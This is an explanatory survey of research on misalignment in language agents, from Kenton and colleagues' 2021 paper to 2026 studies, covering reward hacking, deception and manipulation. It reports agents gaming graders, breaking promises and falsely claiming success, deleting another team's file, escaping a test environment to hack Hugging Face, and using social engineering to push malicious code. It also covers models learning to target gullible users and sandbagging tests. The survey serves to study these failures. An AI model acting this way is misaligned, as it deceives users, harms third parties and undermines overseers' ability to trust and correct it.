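Kenton and colleagues' other example is a question-answering system whose answers affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose investors trust a system that forecasts share prices. If it forecasts 40, they sell until the price reaches 40, and if it forecasts 60, they buy until it reaches 60. Either forecast would come true, so both would earn the same reward for accuracy, and training may favour whichever future is easiest to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system only for forecasts that nobody reads, which removes any benefit from influencing the outcome, but people then have to discard some of the forecasts they wanted.

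### Unfamiliar situations

The remaining kind of misspecification concerns distributional shift, where an agent meets situations unlike those in its training. Often the designer hasn't considered these situations. Even a designer who has may struggle to say which of them the agent should handle, or what should stay the same across them. Many models can fit the training data equally well but behave differently in new situations.

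For example, when someone asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as if the question made sense, saying they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Another user found that GPT-3 could respond sensibly to this and some other nonsense questions if the prompt included examples of how to handle them, but it still gave nonsense answers to many others.

Calling all such failures specification errors stretches the term. In later research, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected more keys than it needed when placed in an environment with many keys and few chests. The reward for opening chests was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal from it. Researchers now usually call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from reward misspecification. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the designer should have provided more varied training, but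 then almost any failure would count as misspecification, and the term would no longer help identify what to fix.

Shah summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in spring 2021 and observed that the conceptual problems resembled those already known for physical agents but showed up in different ways. Shah, who also worked at DeepMind, often followed a summary with an opinion but gave none here. In late 2022, Wood-Thomas (2022) drew on the paper in *AI Alignment and LLMs* to introduce alignment to a Princeton course on language models.

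### Objective gaming

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent trained on an imperfect reward tends to exploit cases where the reward is too high. Most known examples of this in 2021 involved delegate agents, such as the boat that circled for points, but Kenton and colleagues found two that involved language.

One example came from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising text. After enough training against a reward model, a language model produced summaries that the reward model scored highly but people rated poorly.

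A simplified example shows why this got worse with more optimisation. Suppose one in a hundred of the summaries a system might write has a quirk that makes the reward model wrongly score it above all summaries without the quirk. If the system writes ten summaries and submits the highest-scoring one, it will submit a quirky one about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If it chooses from 500, it will submit a quirky one more than 99% of the time. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, and a developer who tested it on ordinary summaries would see little wrong with it.

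The other example came from 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate by bargaining with copies of themselves. The reward accurately measured success in the deal but left out a requirement so obvious that nobody had stated it, which was that the agents keep using human language. One agent developed a private language that worked against earlier versions of itself but that people couldn't understand.

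Collecting new feedback during training helps, because people can give the quirks low ratings as they appear. But doing this continuously is awkward, so the summarisation researchers updated their reward model in batches. New feedback also can't correct an agent whose output fools the people giving it. Another idea is to penalise an agent for side effects, such as making future tasks harder, but Kenton and colleagues couldn't see how to measure these in a conversation. They called for more examples of objective gaming by language agents, in real-world use and in controlled settings.

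### Cheating in 2026

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026), from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking, the current name for objective gaming. The most common label was overeagerness, at 43%. People post about what annoys them and may never notice well-hidden cheating, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents game their objectives.

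Controlled tests are more informative. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), run by the AI security company Gray Swan, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The agents ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Differences this large suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal, and that making agents capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat.

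Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than the 2021 idea of objective gaming because it includes crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Kenton and colleagues had found this kind of side effect hard to define for agents that only talk.

Low cheating rates in a test also don't prove that an agent is safe. An automatic monitor can miss cheating, so the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the rates in its study as lower bounds. All five leading models in that study cheated in tests of hacking skill, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting loopholes in coding tasks, so that software can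 reliably detect when an agent uses one.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a deeper cause. The boat in CoastRunners circled for points without representing what awarded them, but a language model can represent its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjust its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from behaviour because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

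To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
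|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The later version already broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the change came mainly from the documents that associated the grader with honesty. In tests of coding style, the models also increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more suggestible.

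These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how a released model would behave. But they do show that reinforcement learning can produce the inner alignment failure that the 2021 paper warns about, in which a model follows the wrong target while looking right in training. The usual remedy is more varied training, but it may not work here, because a model that correctly anticipates each grader will score well on the new tasks too.

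Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Kenton and colleagues had expected models to pick up each other's errors through training data, which takes months, but agents that share their work can pick them up within a single task.

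### When language agents gained tools

The restriction to text didn't last, because developers began giving language models tools. To do this, a developer writes a program that looks for commands in the model's output, runs them and adds the results to the model's prompt. The model still produces only text, but its commands can now delete files, send emails or spend money. Kenton and colleagues had worried that an agent might manipulate a gatekeeper into granting this sort of access. In practice, developers granted it freely because it made the models more useful.

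Their argument that text systems are easier to control therefore no longer applies to most agents that companies are building. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Like the summariser, those agents were gaming an objective, but they could also damage someone else's systems.

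The term "language agent" also changed meaning. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used it for a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal. The program keeps the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations in files written in ordinary language. It prompts the model with the relevant parts to get a plan, then carries the plan out. Their main example was a simulated town called Smallville, where one such agent decided to run in a local election and spent the day canvassing its neighbours.

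A reader pointed out that an earlier paper had already used the term in another sense, but the new sense prevailed. Su, Yang and colleagues taught a tutorial called *Language Agents* (2024) at a major conference on language processing, and *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) still uses the term for systems built around a language model. Kenton and colleagues would have called many of these systems delegate agents.

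Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also drew a much more hopeful conclusion than the 2021 paper. They argued that language agents bypass reward misspecification, because people can state a goal in English without encoding it in a reward function. Someone who wants a boat to win a race can write "Try to win the race", and the language model has enough common sense to rule out circling for points as a way to win. They thought this should lower estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by roughly a factor of ten.

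Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that language models understand instructions far better than the boat could. But the model inside the agent has its own training history, and often its own reward function. They considered whether a future model might use the agent to pursue goals of its own, but thought this unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs are driving an agent.

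Later evidence has undercut that reassurance. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in about 40%. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the request but set it aside to satisfy the grader.

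## Defining deception and manipulation by language agents (March 2021 onward)

A language agent rewarded for human approval can gain by misleading the people who give that approval. Kenton and colleagues were particularly concerned about deception and manipulation by language agents because language is a useful medium for both. They considered only cases that no person intends. This excludes a fraudster who has a chatbot write fake invoices, because that deception doesn't come from the kind of designer mistake the 2021 paper is about. They wanted definitions that would help designers find and fix their own mistakes, which explains most of their choices.

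### Deception as a signal that pays

Philosophers disagree about what deception is, so Kenton and colleagues turned to biology. The females of some fireflies imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that come to it. A firefly presumably has no views about what the males believe, yet "deception" seems the right word. In a 2005 book on animal communication, the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki defined deception in a way that covers such cases. With one addition by Kenton and colleagues, a signal is deceptive if:

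1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, where Y can be the withholding of a signal;
2. the receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the signaller and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is false in this instance.

In the firefly example, Y is the flash, and X is the claim that a willing female of the male's own species is nearby. Approaching would make sense if X were true, but X is false, and the signaller eats the male when he approaches.

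The addition covers withheld signals, which Searcy and Nowicki had left out because biologists mostly apply that idea to animals that cooperate, and nobody expects cooperation in a fight. People expect an aligned AI to cooperate, so if an assistant finds a serious fault in a program and says nothing, its user will reasonably assume there is nothing to report.

This is a functional definition, meaning it depends on what a signal does and whom it benefits. An intentional definition would also require the signaller to intend the receiver to form a false belief. Kenton and colleagues chose a functional definition because it is hard to ascribe intentions to existing AI systems, and may remain so for future ones. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also takes a functional approach, because researchers still haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions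 to language models.

Benefit is easier to establish for an AI system than for an animal. A biologist has to infer it from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but an AI system's designers chose its training objective and can check whether a response raises the reward or lowers the loss. Kenton and colleagues also allowed benefit to mean success at some other objective that the model has learned, which people would have to infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The benefit clause separates deception from error. Designers may never eliminate every error, because errors have many causes, including chance, but they might prevent deception by changing what benefits the system.

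Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require the receiver to lose anything. But according to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines a deceptive signal as one that systematically conveys misinformation and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. By his definition, an assistant that praises a nervous beginner's dull poem hasn't deceived anyone if the praise helps the beginner. Kenton and colleagues counted white lies as deception because they wanted people to know whether an AI's statements were true, and they expected that an AI could usually help people without deceiving them.

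### Code that nobody tested

Suppose an assistant writes a program for an engineer and adds, "I tested this and it works", though it ran no tests. The engineer installs the program without checking it and gives the answer a thumbs-up, which the developers use as a reward. Y is the assistant's claim, and X is that the assistant tested the program successfully. Installing the program and approving the answer would be appropriate if X were true. X is false, and the approval earns the assistant reward, so the claim is deceptive.

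Now suppose the developers reward the assistant only when an automatic check finds that the program runs correctly. The assistant makes the same claim anyway, perhaps because it learned from messages in which programmers often wrote something similar. The engineer is just as mistaken and takes the same risk. But under the 2021 definition the claim is an error, because the engineer's response can't affect the reward and so doesn't benefit the assistant.

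This distinction helps developers work out what to repair, though an engineer whose website has just crashed may find it absurd. If the agent is rewarded for approval, developers should stop rewarding claims that nobody has checked. Otherwise, they should probably look at the training text.

### Rewarded errors and other hard cases

The benefit clause works less well once approval is part of the reward, because people tend to approve of false answers they believe. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong date for a treaty because most of its training text had the date wrong, and the user gives it a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up would be the right response to a correct answer, and it benefits the assistant, so an innocent mistake counts as deception under the definition. The same goes for almost any mistake that a satisfied user fails to notice.

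In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues count a system as deceptive only if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. "Systematically" excludes a one-time slip, but it doesn't exclude an error the assistant repeats, such as giving everyone the same wrong date. A better test is whether the benefit explains the falsehood. Developers could train another copy of the assistant without the reward for approval and see whether it still gives the wrong date. Kenton and colleagues came close to this test when they wrote that the benefit clause would pick out systematic behaviour that the objective encourages, but their clauses don't require the encouragement to have affected the behaviour.

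A plain language model such as GPT-3 has the opposite problem. Training scores its predictions against text that already exists, so nothing a reader does later can lower its loss. If benefit means lower loss, GPT-3 can't count as deceiving anyone, even if it writes a convincing phishing email. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues raised a related objection to the paper's definition of manipulation. They thought any account of a model's incentives had to consider the whole training setup, because a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, and its objective alone won't reveal them.

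The definition also handles fiction and misleading truths well. Fiction isn't deceptive, because a reader who enjoys a story about dragons doesn't respond as if dragons exist. Misleading truths count as deceptive, as when an assistant that ran the tests and saw them fail writes only "I ran the tests", which the engineer would take to mean that the program had passed.

The definition misses a lie that nobody believes, though, because somebody has to respond as if it were true. It also misses a lie that turns out to be correct, because X has to be false. Suppose an assistant has evidence that a program is broken but tells the engineer that it works, and the program happens to work. Under the definition, this isn't deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a later survey with the same main title, adopt the functional approach and cite Kenton and colleagues for it, but they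 change the clause about X being false. In their formal definition, the receiver's belief has to conflict with the signaller's own belief and needn't be false. This covers the second case, but somebody now has to find out what the model believes, the sort of question a functional definition is supposed to avoid.

### Three routes to manipulation

A chatbot can also get its way without stating anything false, for example by threatening to stop talking to a lonely user. Kenton and colleagues gave manipulation its own definition. A person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits it, and the response results from at least one of the following:

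- The agent's message has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost on anyone who doesn't comply.

Each of these comes from a philosophical account of how people manipulate each other, and Kenton and colleagues thought no single account was enough.

The idea that manipulation bypasses deliberation comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, but nobody has a clear test for when a message bypasses reason. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby pointed out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking seem to bypass reason but aren't obviously manipulative.

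Robert Noggle treated manipulation as trickery. Like deception, it creates a fault in someone's mind, but the fault can be in any mental state, including a desire or an emotion. Someone who "gaslights" a friend creates such a fault by making them doubt their own judgment so that they will take advice. Anne Barnhill added that the faulty state is typically against the victim's interests. But trickery doesn't cover charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work on someone whose beliefs and feelings aren't faulty. In a later survey, Noggle describes an account based on pressure, which covers emotional blackmail but leaves out much of the trickery.

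Joining the accounts with "or" covers cases that a single account would miss, but it also brings in cases that each account wrongly includes. A health warning with a photograph of a diseased lung counts as manipulation if it bypasses deliberation and the chatbot gains from the response. A sad story that earns a good rating may also count, as may a joke that depends on a brief false belief. Kenton and colleagues called this breadth a notable downside. They suggested that some entertainment might not count if the agent made clear that it was entertaining people, but didn't write that exception into the definition.

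They accepted the definition's breadth because they preferred flagging harmless cases to missing harmful ones. For the same reason, they didn't adopt Barnhill's condition about the victim's interests, and they took no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. The definition can therefore be used to flag possible manipulation, but it would make a bad rule for chatbots because following it might prevent them from telling stories.

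Carroll and colleagues found difficulties with four things that a definition of manipulation might mention: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone without any incentive to do so. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether an AI has influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Harm is hard to pin down because some influence that looks manipulative does good. For instance, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change the form, though one could still object that this bypasses their deliberation.

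### Intent, and truth without intent

Tom Everitt, who helped write the functional definitions, later worked on an intentional one with Francis Rhys Ward and two others in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it for two agents, S and T. S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. The definition spells out belief and intention in terms of how each agent would behave if circumstances changed, so it doesn't require reading minds.

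The example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat. It gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T wants to attack only a weak opponent, and its best policy is to attack whenever S retreats. A weak S therefore bluffs by defending, which earns it 2 points instead of the 1 it would get by retreating.

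T believes that S is strong in the sense that T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have acted differently if it had seen that S was weak. If T were never going to attack, a weak S would retreat and collect 3 points. It bluffs only because bluffing prevents the attack, so the bluff is intentional.

This test separates rewarded errors from deception. An assistant that is simply wrong about a treaty's date will give the same date whether or not the answer affects the user's approval, but one that invents test results to win approval will stop if approval is guaranteed. However, people have to run these comparisons, and a large language model is much harder to analyse than a war game. It is sometimes possible, as when Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

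For some purposes, people most need to know about intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. The scale starts with passive deception, such as camouflage, which an animal can't turn off. Next come conditioned deception, a habit that has been rewarded, and tactical deception, which involves more sophisticated social strategy. The paper concentrates on the tactical kind because it includes dangers such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test so that its developers will release it. A detector that flagged every rewarded habit might not help find such cases.

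By contrast, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard that requires neither intent nor benefit. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They also considered which institutions might judge such statements. We similarly hold a surveyor responsible if they certify a house without looking at the roof, whether they lied or were merely careless.

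The approaches give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Case | Functional definition of 2021 | Intentional definition | Ban on negligent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim to have tested code, where approval brings reward | Deception | Deception, if the assistant makes the claim to win approval | Violation |
| The same claim, where nothing depends on the response | Error | No deception | Violation |
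| A wrong date learned from bad text, which the user approves of | Deception | No deception | Violation only if the assistant could have known better |
| "I ran the tests", when they failed and approval brings reward | Deception | Deception, if the assistant is trying to win approval | Perhaps none, because the statement is true |

The ban on negligent falsehoods is the most useful of these for an engineer deciding whether to trust the assistant, as long as something else covers statements that are true but misleading. The functional definition is better for finding faulty rewards, but it needs the extra condition that the benefit explains the behaviour.

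### Debate and separate raters

By 2021, researchers had studied how to detect deception in human language, for example in Italian court cases, but Kenton and colleagues knew of no such work on general text written by AI. They knew that the 2017 negotiating agents, one of which developed a private language, had also learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

One remedy Kenton and colleagues discussed was debate before a human judge, a method Irving had worked on at OpenAI. If one debater claims to have tested a program, the other can win by pointing out that there is no record of a test. The hope is that in every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For this to work, lying must be harder than refuting a lie.

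Kenton and colleagues weren't sure that debate between AI systems favors the truth. Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, and a simple lie can be easier to believe than a complicated truth. The debaters might need to look up and cite evidence, because a judge can't easily assess a bare denial.

Kenton and colleagues also drew a worry about debate from complexity theory. If the judge can carry out only computations of modest length, reinforcement learning with that judge can solve problems in the class NP, where the judge can check a solution once someone presents it. Debate can reach the class PSPACE, which includes problems about who wins certain long games with alternating moves, because each debater can attack the other's weakest step. Advocates of debate regard this extra power as its main attraction, but Kenton and colleagues observed that it might also make agents more convincing,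 and so possibly more deceptive. They still thought it probably better to have debating agents than not, hoping that what convinces people correlates well with the truth.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that human ratings could penalise manipulation, provided that the raters weren't being manipulated themselves. Someone other than the user could do the rating. For example, a stranger reading the transcript may judge a chatbot's flattery better than a user it has flattered for an hour. They said only that "perhaps" this approach would work. They had more definite doubts about some existing proposals to stop agents from tampering with feedback. These required forms of reasoning that nobody knew how to implement fully, or made it harder for users to correct a faulty reward.

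Another approach is to remove any benefit an agent gets from influencing people, but this also removes its incentive to inform them. When Sahbane and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents stopped bluffing in the war game. In another game, where an agent could score only by telling its partner which of three numbers to bet on, it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues did better with "shielding", which tests each new strategy against the intentional definition and rejects it if it is deceptive. But their version checks every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

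### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users supply the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and scored the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies that scored especially well and away from those that scored especially badly.

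In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad score when told about an error. The assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the untested code example, and it meets every clause of the 2021 definition because the user acts as if there is a ticket, the assistant benefits from the good score, and there is no ticket. Sometimes the assistant carried on as if it had never tried to book, which is deception by withholding information.

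In another setting, users talked about their problems as they would to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave them backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage destructive behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of a hundred conversations would include, on average, only two with gameable users. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

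Williams and colleagues called the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than adopting either of the 2021 definitions, and kept the older term, "feedback tampering", for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. When they gave the model a private space for reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate people for those people's own benefit. Whether this reasoning was sincere would matter under an intentional definition but not under the functional one. Nobody can be sure that such text reflects how a model reaches its answers.

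The experiments also tested something close to Kenton and colleagues' separate rater, using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a false statement more easily than a suspicious change of subject. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve the assistant's scores on safety tests, which could make developers overconfident.

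The largest weakness of this evidence is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues replied that repeatedly training a model on real users' reactions to harmful advice would be expensive and possibly unethical. They pointed to a same-year study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Evaluators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. This favours using separate raters, though it protects against targeting more than against lies that would fool anyone.

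Something similar happened to real users six months later, when OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

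Part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder also reports that the chatbot's memory of past conversations strengthened the effect. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the release, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to good results on its other tests.

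OpenAI described the behaviour as sycophancy and didn't classify it as deception or manipulation. By the 2021 definitions, some of it was probably both. A user who hears that a bad plan is brilliant, believes it and clicks the thumbs-up has responded to a false claim in a way that benefits the model. Fuelling someone's anger can create a faulty emotion even without a false claim. The incident shows that the danger isn't confined to simulated users, but it is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments because OpenAI changed several things at once.

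### Google DeepMind's later studies of manipulation

Kenton and Everitt returned to the subject with a larger group in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). They distinguished rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation. They call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. They treat deception as the special case that instils false beliefs, quoting Park and colleagues' definition.

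This definition differs from the 2021 one in two ways. The AI doesn't have to benefit, so a chatbot that learned to manipulate by imitation now counts. The output only has to be likely to work, so an attempt counts even if the user sees through it. El-Sayed and colleagues also took the moral position that the 2021 paper had avoided. They argued that persuasion can harm people through its process or its outcome, and that manipulation always involves some harm of the first kind. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising may improve the client's health but still wrong them. A good argument for feeding a child a nutritious meal will do harm if nobody knows that the child is allergic to it.

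In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. It is narrower than either definition and addresses deliberate misuse, which the 2021 paper had set aside.

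The most thorough measurements so far are in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which uses El-Sayed and colleagues' account of manipulation. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

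The model always had a hidden goal. With some participants, it was instructed to pursue that goal using manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. With others, it was given no such tactics and was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, another language model found a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the others.

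More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and maligning other people with more, though Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. The model had the most influence on investments and the least on health, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries differed significantly. A company that tested its model only on American voters would therefore learn little about how it affects Indian patients.

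The study doesn't show how much of the influence came from manipulation, because its measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. The 8.8% figure also depends on how manipulation is defined. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that definition, an entirely factual conversation in Akbulut and colleagues' study could count as manipulation because the model was concealing its goal, but a chatbot that openly made a user feel guilty might not count.

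The AI Security Institute has avoided much of this difficulty by studying influence of every kind. Its researchers have run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The institute also reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity problem went beyond its permitted task and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was in much the same position as the human gatekeeper Kenton and colleagues had worried about.

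## Whether misalignment lies in the agent or in its social setting (2021 to 2023)

A chatbot that flatters its users will probably do more harm to an isolated teenager than to a bored office worker, though both are talking to the same model. To prevent the harm, someone could retrain the model, or change who uses it and what other help those people have. Between 2021 and 2023, DeepMind's researchers wrote some papers that started from the model and others that started from its social setting.

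The company's alignment team started with the agent. In its 2022 recruiting, it said it wanted to avoid failures in which a system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". On this view, misalignment is a fault in what a trained system does or aims at, so researchers should study how training produces the fault. The 2021 paper on language agents had a similar focus, although it didn't require the agent to act knowingly. Kenton and colleagues considered only direct harms that result from a designer's mistake. They set aside malicious use, misplaced trust, job losses, benefits that go mainly to richer countries, and worse performance for speakers of some dialects. They called these issues important and their own work complementary to research on them.

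The sociotechnical framing starts with the observation that a technology needs both machines and people to work. The same model can help or harm depending on who deploys it, who relies on it and who suffers from its errors. This framing draws on safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a hazardous plant by checking each component for faults and adding up the results. Nancy Leveson and others argued that this method fails for complex systems, where parts can interact to cause an accident even when each works as designed.

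The two framings are compatible, and the 2021 paper didn't keep strictly to one. VentureBeat's *Researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models* quotes a warning from DeepMind researchers that language agents could produce "value lock-in", making bad norms harder to challenge. This would harm a whole society, even if it began with a designer's mistake.

### Fairness as a kind of alignment

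In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) tried to bring together research on algorithmic fairness and advanced AI. They began with older technologies. A mayor of Atlanta, for instance, described the route of a new interstate highway as a boundary between white and Black neighbourhoods. A road makes some ways of living easier and others harder for decades, even though it has no aims. Gabriel and Ghazavi thought an "agent-centric view of ethics", which looks only at individual decisions, easily misses this.

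Gabriel and Ghazavi also thought that AI differs from technologies such as roads and hammers, because a trained model can respond to its surroundings and find solutions that surprise its designers. We can ask whether engineers showed compassion when they designed a bus network, but with an AI system we can also ask whether the system itself is compassionate, judging by how it would behave across a wide range of circumstances. They therefore needed to look at the agent as well as the society around it.

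They used the term "social value misalignment" for systems that conflict with fairness or with what society wants, such as facial analysis software that works worse for women and people who aren't white. They also observed that technical researchers mostly discussed "one-to-one" alignment, between one person and one agent. A system that affects millions of people needs principles that those people can widely endorse. Fairness researchers were already asking which data to train on and how to justify the choice.

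The two fields share some problems, notably the use of a bad proxy for what people want. But problems that are both called misalignment may need different remedies. Training on more representative photographs may fix facial analysis software, but it won't help with an agent that gains by preventing people from switching it off. And a biased parole tool may be doing exactly what the government that bought it wanted, in which case the misalignment is between the government and the people it judges.

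### A catalogue of 21 risks

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues sorted 21 risks of using language models into six areas and marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The 23 contributors included Kenton, Irving and Gabriel.

| Area | Risks | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model accurately reflects unjust or toxic patterns in its training text | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
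| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | The chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers |
| Misinformation | 3 | The model assigns high probability to false or poor information | A user follows bad medical advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | A fraudster writes personalised scams |
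| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People converse with the model directly | A user overestimates a chatbot that seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Customer service staff end up monitoring a chatbot |

Weidinger and colleagues traced risks to their origins because harms that look alike can have different causes. Suppose a chatbot reveals that someone is ill. If it memorised the diagnosis from its training text, developers can remove such records, or use training methods that limit how much the model retains from any one record. If it inferred the illness from how the person writes, there is no record to remove, and the remedy may be to restrict how companies use the model. The origin of a risk isn't always the best place to intervene, because a fix further downstream is sometimes easier.

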